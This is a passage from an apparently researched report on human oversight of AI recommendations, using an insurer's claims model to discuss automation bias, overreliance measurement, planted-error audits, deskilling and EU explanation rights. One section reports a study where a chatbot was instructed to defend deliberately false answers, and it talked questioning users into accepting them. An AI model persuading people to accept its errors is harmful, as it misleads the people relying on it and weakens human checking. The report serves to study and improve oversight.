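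The 79.8% is an agreement fraction, so it includes people who would have given the chatbot's wrong answer unaided. Many people would have, and Shaw and Nave recorded no first answers that could identify them. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned access to the chatbot. If access made no difference on the questions where people left the chatbot closed, the 14.3-point fall came entirely from the 52.8% of questions where they opened it, and accuracy on those fell by about 27 points. That effect is still large, but much smaller than a reader might infer from the 79.8%.

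The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it averaged about 51% correct across both kinds of question, better than they did alone, because its right answers raised accuracy more than its wrong answers lowered it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. The confidence ratings are more worrying. They averaged 77.0% for people with access and 65.3% for those without, and were not significantly lower for people who had met more wrong answers. A handler's own opinion of how well she is checking the model is therefore weak evidence.

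Shaw and Nave ran two other experiments. In one, they put people under time pressure. In the other, they paid people for each right answer and gave them immediate feedback. Both changes affected overall accuracy, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered it. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

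Most of this research, including the work with puzzles, is far removed from professional work. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or paid online workers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a rare trial with professionals, conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. The researchers randomly assigned each physician either error-free suggestions or a set into which they had inserted clinically serious errors. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted the suggestions, and those who received the flawed set scored significantly lower.

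Akhtar (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, preregistered the trial and planned to treat the gap between the groups as a measure of automation bias. The gap probably reflects more than that, because physicians in the error-free group had good advice on every case, and part of their lead may come from this extra help. Adding a third group with no AI, or recording physicians' answers before they saw the AI's advice, would have separated this help from the harm done by bad advice. The trial is still fairly persuasive evidence that training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice, even though they were free to ignore the tool. This is the finding that matters most to the insurer.

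Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a number and a traffic-light colour based on the average of ratings from three models from different families. Physicians in this group scored significantly higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

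In Guo and colleagues' terms, the general accuracy figure might correct how often people follow the model, while the traffic light might help them recognise when to follow it. The trial tested the two together, so its result does not show which one worked. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis would favour the traffic light. An insurer could copy it by having a second and third model rate each recommendation, but should first check that the ratings are worse for its 40 claims with wrong recommendations. If all three models misread slow leaks in the same way, a green light would make the error more convincing.

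### Confident wording

The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments always sounded sure of itself. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how much such wording matters, and whether the answer depends on the language. Their measure multiplies two rates:

Overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that people rely on

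For the first rate, the researchers had three language models from 2024 answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted the models to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm certain", and native or advanced speakers then rated how much certainty the phrases expressed. For the second rate, bilingual people saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Each person did this in English and in either French, German or Japanese.

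GPT-4o was wrong in 11.3% of its strongly worded English answers, and people relied on 66.3% of strongly worded English openings, so the risk that such an answer is wrong and someone relies on it is 7.5%. In Japanese the two rates are 14.9% and 78.9%, and the risk is 11.7%. French and German fall in between. The risk was highest in Japanese even though GPT-4o hedged far more often in Japanese than in English. The same people who took a hedge seriously in English were more inclined to disregard it in Japanese, where "I think" is a common way to be polite. Someone who had tested only in English would have expected the extra hedging to protect Japanese users.

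This pattern deserves more weight than the exact percentages. The two rates come from different sets of questions, and multiplying them assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. Participants in the experiment had little way to tell the two apart because they saw no answers, but a handler with the claim in front of her might notice a mistake. The models are also two years old, and raters agreed only moderately about which phrases were strong. The insurer does not need to multiply the rates, because its test directly measures how often handlers accept wrong advice.

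The insurer can still use the idea. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements, which express no level of certainty, even more than on emphatic ones. The claims model's bare "refuse" is one such statement. The insurer could add a hedge to the model's lowest-confidence recommendations. It first has to check on settled claims whether those recommendations are wrong more often than the rest, because the hedge is only useful if they are. It could then show the hedged version to a random half of its handlers and compare relative self-reliance in the two groups. If it works in several languages, it should run the comparison in each of them.

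### Why chat is harder to test

All of these measures work best when the AI gives one piece of advice and the person accepts or rejects it. Suppose the insurer replaces its "approve" or "refuse" box with a chat window. A handler asks about the burst pipe and gets the answer that it was a slow leak. She objects, and the model changes its answer to match hers. She asks how much to pay, lowers the figure after a further exchange, and uses the model to draft the letter, which gives the right cause of damage but the wrong excess (the part of the loss that the customer pays). It is hard to say which output counts as the advice, or whether the handler was following the model or the model was following her.

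Ibrahim and colleagues describe three difficulties, all of which appear in this conversation. First, the influence builds up over many turns, so no clear point separates a first answer from a final one. Second, the output is partly right, and the handler may rely on one sentence while rejecting the next. Third, some questions have no agreed answer to compare with. Two experienced handlers might reasonably offer the same customer quite different goodwill payments.

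They suggest measuring reliance in more detail. For written work, researchers can calculate how much a person edited the AI's draft, or compare the two texts sentence by sentence. Repeating this over the conversation can show whether an early suggestion determined the later ones. These methods measure how much of the AI's text people keep, but not whether they were right to keep it. A handler who checks a perfect letter and sends it unchanged gets the same score as one who sends it without reading it.

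Ibrahim and colleagues also propose judging reliance by its outcome. By their definition, a person overrelies if she uses the model and doesn't achieve what she wanted, and underrelies if she fails without it where it would have helped. This works even where there is no single right answer, and they recommend waiting days or weeks for the outcome where necessary. But outcomes also depend on luck. If a handler follows sound advice to pay a claim and the customer later turns out to have lied, the handler has "overrelied" despite doing nothing wrong. If she accepts nonsense from the model and the customer doesn't mind, her reliance counts as a success. The definition therefore seems better suited to comparing large groups than to judging one conversation.

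Monitoring could also record whether people open sources, ask follow-up questions or feel confident, and test them with planted errors. Planted errors are the easiest of these to interpret. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. They put plausible false information into the chatbot's answers and measured how much of it reached people's final work. Because they knew which statements were false, they could track them without having to decide which turn was the advice. The participants came mostly from two universities and were told to use the chatbot, so the amount they let through is a poor guide to how professionals behave when they can choose whether to use one.

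For the insurer, the tracer could be a wrong excess or a policy clause that does not exist. The test would count how many such errors reach the finished letter, and score the cause of damage, the clause and the amount separately. For goodwill payments, several experienced handlers could first decide the same cases without the model, and a suggestion would count as wrong only if it fell outside the range of their decisions. The test would still miss subtler influence, such as when the model's output keeps a handler from thinking to ask a question.

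### Whether better models will end the problem

One objection is that if models keep improving, there will be fewer wrong answers to accept. This is largely correct for the insurer's existing work. At an error rate of 8%, handlers accept about 560 wrong recommendations a month. If a better model reduced the rate to 1%, they would accept at most 100, even if they approved every recommendation without reading the file. Training courses and warning labels are unlikely to reduce the number as much.

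Ibrahim and colleagues reply that a more capable system's errors are harder to detect because its output is more convincing, and that people will have to oversee such systems anyway for legal and social reasons. The first point is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it. An insurer could test it by collecting real errors from its old and new models and comparing how often handlers catch the errors from each. Even if handlers catch a smaller share of the new model's errors, the total number they accept can still fall steeply if the new model makes far fewer.

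With a better model, the insurer should worry more about handlers overruling correct recommendations. If the model's error rate were 1% and handlers still overruled one correct recommendation in 16, as in the test, they would wrongly overrule about 620 recommendations a month and catch perhaps 30 real errors. A rational decision-maker with little evidence of her own would follow such a model nearly always. Guo and colleagues found something similar in an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even perfect use of their answers would have added very little.

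A handler who nearly always follows the model is no longer much of a check on it. If the law or the insurer's promise to its customers still requires a person to make the decision, the insurer needs to know whether she can spot the few wrong recommendations. Ordinary audits would hardly show this, since a random sample of 200 files would contain about two errors, so the insurer would depend on planted errors more than it does now.

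Organisations also tend to use a system more widely once it has worked well. An insurer whose model has a good record on easier claims, such as burst pipes, may feel safe using it for house fires and disputed injuries, where nobody has measured its error rate and a single mistake costs far more. The insurer would therefore need to repeat the 200-claim test for each new type of claim before handlers see recommendations for it.

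## Watching for overreliance in daily use

The 200-claim test shows how handlers behave when they know someone is testing them. For the rest of the year, the insurer has to judge from ordinary work. The easiest number to get is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that handlers follow, because the claims software can calculate it every night. Suppose it is 97%.

### What a 97% acceptance rate proves

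If handlers accept 97% of 10,000 recommendations, they overrule 300. The model gets 800 wrong. Even if every override corrected an error, handlers would still have accepted 500 wrong recommendations, or 5% of all claims. In general:

Wrong recommendations accepted ≥ acceptance rate + error rate − 100%

The true number could be as high as 800 if all 300 overrides were mistakes. The minimum also depends on how precisely the insurer knows the error rate. If the 8% comes from 16 wrong files in a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 12.6%, which puts the minimum between 200 and 960 claims.

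A high acceptance rate can therefore prove that errors are getting through, but handlers may still be missing errors when the rate is lower. At 90% acceptance, the formula gives a negative number, so the minimum number of missed errors is zero. Handlers might have caught all 800 errors and overruled 200 right recommendations, or missed all 800 and overruled 1,000 right ones. At the rates from the 200-claim test, handlers would override 815 recommendations a month. That is 8% of claims, almost exactly the model's error rate, so it would look ideal on a dashboard even though most of the overrides would be mistakes.

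The rate is more useful for spotting extremes. If a handler decides 400 claims a month and accepts every recommendation, she has probably accepted about 32 wrong ones, unless her claims are unusually easy.

### Planting errors in live work

The insurer knows in advance that a planted error is wrong, so it can check whether handlers catch it. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show which recommendations were wrong. Suppose the auditors plant 60 errors in one month's work, spread over 25 handlers, who catch 21. The catch rate is 35%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 48% (by Wilson's formula, which suits small samples). If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, handlers miss between 420 and 610 of the month's 800 real errors.

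The acceptance rate is a check on this result. Handlers who overrule only 300 recommendations can catch at most 300 of the 800 errors, or 37.5%, so the top of the interval is implausible. If they had caught 60% of the planted errors, the insurer would have had good reason to think the planted ones were easier to spot than real ones.

Airports have done this for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing X-ray machines that would show baggage screeners fake images of guns and other weapons at random and record their responses. This technique is called threat image projection. Software adds a pre-recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the machine immediately shows whether it was projected.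 The projections measure performance and also let screeners see threats more often, which matters because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners detect real items. It covers about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compares their scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners detected a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that someone finds 90% of real threats. The insurer should likewise trust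 a change in its 35% figure more than the figure itself.

Buser and colleagues also calculated how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. About 100 per person were enough for a rough comparison while the images were still fairly difficult. Decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, require higher reliability, which took between 159 and 324 projections per person depending on the period. At two or three planted errors per handler per month, the insurer would need more than three years to reach 100. It can use the results to measure the department, but should not use them to rank or discipline individual handlers.

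Planted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. About a third looked unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. This was true of 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. An invented policy clause in an otherwise tidy file could stand out in the same way, so the auditors should reuse mistakes the model has actually made and plant them in the same kinds of claims.

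### Keeping planted errors from causing harm

When an airport screener detects a projected threat image, the image disappears and the screener examines the bag again without it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also describes a message that reports a miss if the screener has not responded within a set time. The insurer needs equivalent safeguards, because a planted error that nobody catches could otherwise cause someone's claim to be refused.

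The safest method is to put disguised copies of closed claims into the normal queue, because no customer is waiting for the answer and the software can block any payment or letter. If the auditors have to alter the recommendation on a live claim, the software should hold the handler's decision, show her the error and the original recommendation, and have her decide again. Either way, someone outside the claims department should keep the list of planted files and be able to stop the test. The insurer also has to leave the planted recommendations out of its accuracy figures and any training data. Handlers should know that the programme exists, as the screeners did, but not which files belong to it.

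Using whole closed claims also lets the auditors include some with correct recommendations and count how many of these the handlers overrule. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms, because their system added threats to real bags and recorded rejections of ordinary bags only as totals, which included bags rejected for other reasons, such as oversized liquids.

The tests take a moderate amount of time. At 20 minutes a claim, 60 planted claims take handlers 20 hours a month, plus the auditors' preparation time. A less obvious risk is that handlers may come to treat wrong advice as just part of a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contained no projection. This is one of their reasons for keeping covert tests, and it is also a reason for the insurer to review real decisions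 as well as planted claims.

### Reviewing real decisions

In a blind second review, an experienced person decides a sample of files without seeing the model's recommendation or the handler's decision. This matters because people anchor on a number or verdict once they see it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. Seeing the score drew people's decisions towards it but did not make them more accurate.

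The insurer's auditors already reopen 200 files a month, so they only need to change the order in which they see the information. But those 200 files contain only about 16 wrong recommendations. If handlers caught five of them, the catch rate would be 31%, with an interval of 14% to 56%. Six months of reviews at the same catch rate would narrow the interval to about 23% to 41%. A third person has to settle disagreements, because the reviewer may be the one who is wrong.

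Reviewing the overrides is more efficient because there are only 300. Suppose the auditors check 100 of them and find that 80 corrected an error. Handlers then catch about 240 of the model's estimated 800 errors a month and miss about 560. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the estimate of 800. If the model made 1,200 errors, handlers would still catch about 240 but miss about 960.

### What clicks and conversations can show

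Software can also collect signs of how people work, which is cheaper than checking whether they were right.

| Signal | What it can show | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on a file | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the documents | Almost nothing | A long time may mean a phone call |
| Documents opened | Refusals made without opening the plumber's report | A small change to the software | Handlers may click on documents without reading them |
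| Edits to drafts | Letters sent word for word | Software to compare the two texts | A correct draft needs no edits |
| Patterns across conversations | Handlers who ask the model what to decide instead of what a clause says | An analyst, and safeguards for private data | The text doesn't show what the handler checked elsewhere |

The first two signals are much stronger evidence that a handler didn't check a refusal than that she did. If she accepts the refusal after 15 seconds without opening the policy, she almost certainly didn't check it, but she may also spend ten minutes and open everything without checking it.

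Liu and colleagues, who planted false information in a chatbot's answers to 77 people, also used a browser extension to record those people's clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut the records into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and compared the groups with how much false information each person had accepted. Of 154 groups, 54 held up on data set aside for testing, and 18 of those were associated with notably high or low overreliance.

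When planning a trip, people who overrelied on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Careful people did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. They also tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot. In the quiz, which asked people to rank survival equipment, those who overrelied went back to the chatbot for each item, while careful people read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. When summarising an article, careful people corrected particular phrases, while those who overrelied jumped around the page and moved large blocks of text.

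In the last pattern, which is the most interesting for a chat tool, nine people paused, doubted the chatbot's ranking, asked it follow-up questions and then accepted the wrong answer anyway. One wrote that it "convinced me". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, so other chatbots may be less persuasive. Even so, the insurer shouldn't count follow-up questions to the model as checks on its answers. Opening the plumber's report is better evidence that someone checked.

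These patterns are worth investigating, but the evidence for them is limited. Each person's overreliance score for a task applied to every stretch of that task's record, so the thousands of stretches are still evidence about only 77 people. A 15-minute limit could also have caused some of the hurried copying. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. The insurer can use the planted errors to find out which signals work for its own staff. For example, if handlers opened the policy for 18 of the 21 errors they caught but only 10 of the 39 they missed, unopened policies are worth watching.

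Analysing many conversations together can show that people have begun to give the model new kinds of task, but it is less good at showing why. Rao and colleagues give the example of Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study patterns in conversations with its models, which cannot definitively determine users' intentions. A rise in questions like "should I pay this?" might mean that handlers are leaving decisions to the model, or that they like a second opinion after making their own.

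### Dependence and loss of skill

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, which happens on a particular occasion, from dependence, a lasting habit of letting the AI do what a person could do without it. Either can occur without the other. A handler who follows the AI's advice only when it is right never overrelies, but after two years she may have forgotten how to tell a burst pipe from a slow leak. This matters to the insurer because, if a model update is bad, it plans to suspend the recommendations and go back to manual handling.

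The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

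This is a large drop, but the study can't show that AI caused it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists changes over time, a different mix of patients and the season as other possible causes. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. In a published reply to letters about the study, three of the researchers describe it as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

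Two other colonoscopy studies found no such loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses Okumura and colleagues' three-year study of more than 4,700 examinations. Detection without AI did not get worse, and doctors who were already good at it improved. But the study took place at a single centre and included no beginners, and some of its team were developers of the AI system.

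The strongest evidence from 2026 is a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The change from before to afterwards was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, and also did not change significantly.

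This design is better because it follows the same doctors before and after the AI was removed, but everyone went through the phases in the same order. For the inexperienced doctors, the phases lasted about two years on average, long enough for ordinary learning to hide some loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp between a 24% fall and a 12% rise, while the Polish result is compatible with falls of 11% to 47%. The two studies used different AI systems and counted different growths, but on a rough comparison, a loss of two to five percentage points would fit both. A large loss of skill within months therefore does not seem inevitable, though a small one remains possible.

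Randomised experiments have found short-term effects in the general public. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. They got 57% of the last three problems right, against 74% for people who had never had the assistant. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the assistant let weak participants pass that filter. In a second experiment with 585 people, the researchers filtered participants by a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant.

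The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the gap may partly reflect a lack of effort. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reasonably argues that such results do not by themselves establish a durable loss of skill. They still give the insurer a reason to measure unaided performance directly. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that among people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles, scores with that help overestimated how well they would do without it.

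In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues suggest regularly working with the AI switched off and recording performance with and without it separately. The insurer could use handlers' first answers in the 200-claim test, which were right 70% of the time, as its baseline. It would need about 960 claims in each of two such tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of six percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. If some offices don't have the tool yet, the insurer could also introduce it in random order and compare unaided scores between offices, which would avoid the main weakness of the Polish study.

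### Remedies and their side effects

Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by more than eleven to one, so a remedy that makes handlers slightly more suspicious of everything can easily do harm. Suppose handlers currently catch 280 of the 800 errors and wrongly overrule 20 right recommendations, which makes 540 wrong decisions a month. After a new warning, they catch 400 errors but overrule 184 right recommendations (2%), so wrong decisions rise to 584. The insurer should therefore count both kinds of mistake before and after any change.

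Handlers know better where to be suspicious if they can see how uncertain the model is. Traffic-light ratings, combined with an accuracy figure, helped doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues note that models often estimate their own certainty badly, and people may be less careful when they see no warning. Suppose the insurer flags the 1,000 least certain recommendations, which contain half of the 800 errors. If handlers then catch 70% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the others, they catch 320, just 40 more than before.

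Forcing a first answer means hiding the recommendation until the handler has recorded her own decision. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, this did not clearly improve accuracy, and Liu and colleagues warn that such measures add mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice. Forcing a first answer may be more useful for preserving skill. In the second fractions experiment, people who had asked the AI for hints later got 76% right, compared with 65% for those who had asked for answers, although participants chose how to use the AI. The insurer could require a first answer on a random tenth of claims. This would give handlers regular practice and produce about 1,000 unaided decisions a month, some of which the auditors could check.

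Friction makes it slower to use or accept the AI's output. Wu and colleagues found that people asked for help more often when the cost of asking was lower. The insurer could disable the "accept" button until the handler has opened the policy, though she could open it without reading it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement. Many systems ask for a reason only when someone overrules the model, which makes agreeing quicker. Requiring a reason either way removes that incentive, but it means more typing and probably some copied phrases.

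The evidence on training is discouraging. Trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still scored lower when the advice contained serious errors. However, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Showing handlers the planted errors they missed is easy to add, and is closer to the feedback that baggage screeners receive.

None of these measures will work if handlers have no time for them. With 25 handlers and 20 working days, each handler decides 20 claims a day and has 24 minutes per claim. If the insurer counts on the model to halve the staff, each handler has only 12 minutes per claim and may not read the plumber's report. Limiting the number of claims each handler decides per day costs more in salaries than any other remedy here, and none of these studies measured how much it would help.

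People can review fewer cases when a model's confidence better separates its errors from its correct answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. An insurer choosing between two models should therefore check how well each model's confidence identifies its errors, as well as how many errors it makes.

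It should also repeat its measurements some months after introducing a remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Evidence from everyday work is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most writing on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks.

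### What Article 14 asks

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that lets human overseers understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system automatically or too much, particularly when it gives recommendations for human decisions. The claims model is probably not high-risk, but the insurer could sensibly use the article as a guide.

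*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways to check compliance, one of which is a checklist. An inspector might check whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. This needs few resources, and two inspectors would probably agree on the result. But an insurer could truthfully tick every box even if its handlers missed 39 of 60 planted errors.

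The alternative is to observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect wrong output and override it correctly. Planting errors is a fairly direct way to do this. But Article 14 requires that people be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system, and it sets no minimum catch rate, so an inspector shown a 35% catch rate would have no legal figure to compare it with. The right figure would also depend on how much harm an error can do and how many of the errors anyone could find from the file alone. How often to repeat the check is also unsettled.

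## Deciding what must be explained, and to whom

Human oversight catches some of the model's errors, but the insurer must also be able to explain a particular decision. When the model misreads the burst pipe as a slow leak and the handler refuses the claim, at least four people may want an explanation, and an explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the others.

### Who needs an explanation

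The customer wants to know why the insurer refused and how to get the decision changed. A useful letter names the policy clause and the facts the insurer relied on, says what evidence would change the decision, and gives the appeal deadline. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. If the letter says the plumber found gradual leakage, this customer can send back the plumber's report and point to the word "burst".

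Before she decides, the claims handler needs to know when to doubt the model's recommendation. A paragraph justifying the refusal is little help to her, because the model can write an equally fluent one for a wrong refusal. She would learn more from a note that the model is wrong on a quarter of claims where the customer and the plumber describe the leak differently.

An engineer looking for the cause of the error needs the exact text the model received, including the prompt and the policy wording that the software fetched, and a way to run the claim again with one thing changed. If the software fetched last year's policy, the model may have reasoned well from the wrong document.

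The auditor asks whether the process followed its rules: whether the approved version was running, whether someone with authority made the decision, and whether a different person heard the appeal. With good records, the auditor can answer most of these questions even if nobody understands how the model works.

Explaining one decision, explaining the model in general and accounting for the whole process are separate tasks. If an insurer refuses a customer's claim for a burst pipe, telling her that the model is right on 92% of claims does not explain why her claim was refused. A single refusal letter would not show that the model does worse on claims written in a second language. A record that everyone followed the procedure does not establish that the refusal was correct, because the pipe may still have burst.

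The insurer's refusal also has two sets of reasons, those behind the model's recommendation and those behind the handler's agreement. If she read the policy and the plumber's report, she can truthfully tell the customer which clause she applied and why, even if nobody can say what produced the model's output. If she accepted the recommendation without reading anything, the only reason she can truthfully give is that the model recommended refusal and she agreed. Overreliance therefore creates gaps in explanation that a careful handler would have prevented.

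### The four NIST principles

NIST set out a widely used test in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312, 2021). The guidance is voluntary.

The first principle, "explanation", requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Reasons that are wrong or unreadable can still satisfy it. The "meaningful" principle requires that the intended recipients can understand the explanation, so one that works for an engineer may not work for a customer. "Explanation accuracy" requires the explanation to correctly reflect what produced the output. This is separate from the accuracy of the decision, because an explanation can correctly describe how a system reached a wrong answer. "Knowledge limits" requires a system to operate only in the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output.

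The paragraph about gradual leakage in the burst-pipe letter meets the first principle and probably the second, but nobody at the insurer knows whether it meets the third. Accuracy and meaning can conflict, since a complete account of what happened inside a large model would be too long for anyone to follow. The fourth principle is perhaps the most useful to the handler. If the insurer tested the model only on household claims, it could program the tool to give no recommendation on a claim for a leaking boat.

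### European rights to an explanation

Article 13 of the AI Act sets out what providers of high-risk systems must tell deployers (European Commission, *Article 13*). Their instructions must state the accuracy a deployer can expect and the known circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities for providing information that helps explain its output. "Where applicable" gives some leeway to providers whose systems have few such capabilities, but the article separately requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output. Because the information goes to the deployer, it helps the handler and the engineer more than the customer. The rule applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

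Article 86 gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions the right to an explanation from the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". This requires much less than explaining how the model works. The right also applies when a decision is not fully automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal.

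It is not entirely clear when Article 86 began to apply. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The general date of 2 August 2026 therefore seems to apply, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments did not change that date. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody has the right to an explanation before then. The August 2026 date fits the wording better, and a bank that scores borrowers with AI would be wise to answer requests for explanations now.

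The insurer probably has no obligations under either article, because its claims model is unlikely to be high-risk. But according to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if any of its functions is high-risk. If a health insurer also used its claims tool to recommend whose policy to cancel, the entire tool could become high-risk.

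The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. For such decisions, Article 15 gives the person affected a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The leading case on what this means is C-203/22, which the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. The court ruled that the controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied".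 According to the press release published by IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet used.

The word "actually" matters most for monitoring, because it rules out a well-written reason that had nothing to do with the result. The controller does not have to hand over the algorithm, and the Court did not regard a complex formula as an adequate explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer late payment. Trade secrets do not automatically excuse a company from explaining. As Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes, they can lead to closed proceedings where an authority or court weighs secrecy against the customer's right.

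The insurer's process does not look solely automated, because a handler makes the decision. But in an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It is unsettled how far this reasoning extends to a company's own staff. An insurer whose handlers missed 39 of 60 planted errors would find it harder to argue that the handlers, not the model, make the decisions. Its overreliance figures could therefore affect what explanation it owes its customers.

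Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. An opinion piece published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR. That seems right for fully automated decisions, but Article 86 could still matter for the many high-risk decisions that a person makes on a model's advice. The GDPR may also change, since the amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

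### American rules on refusing credit

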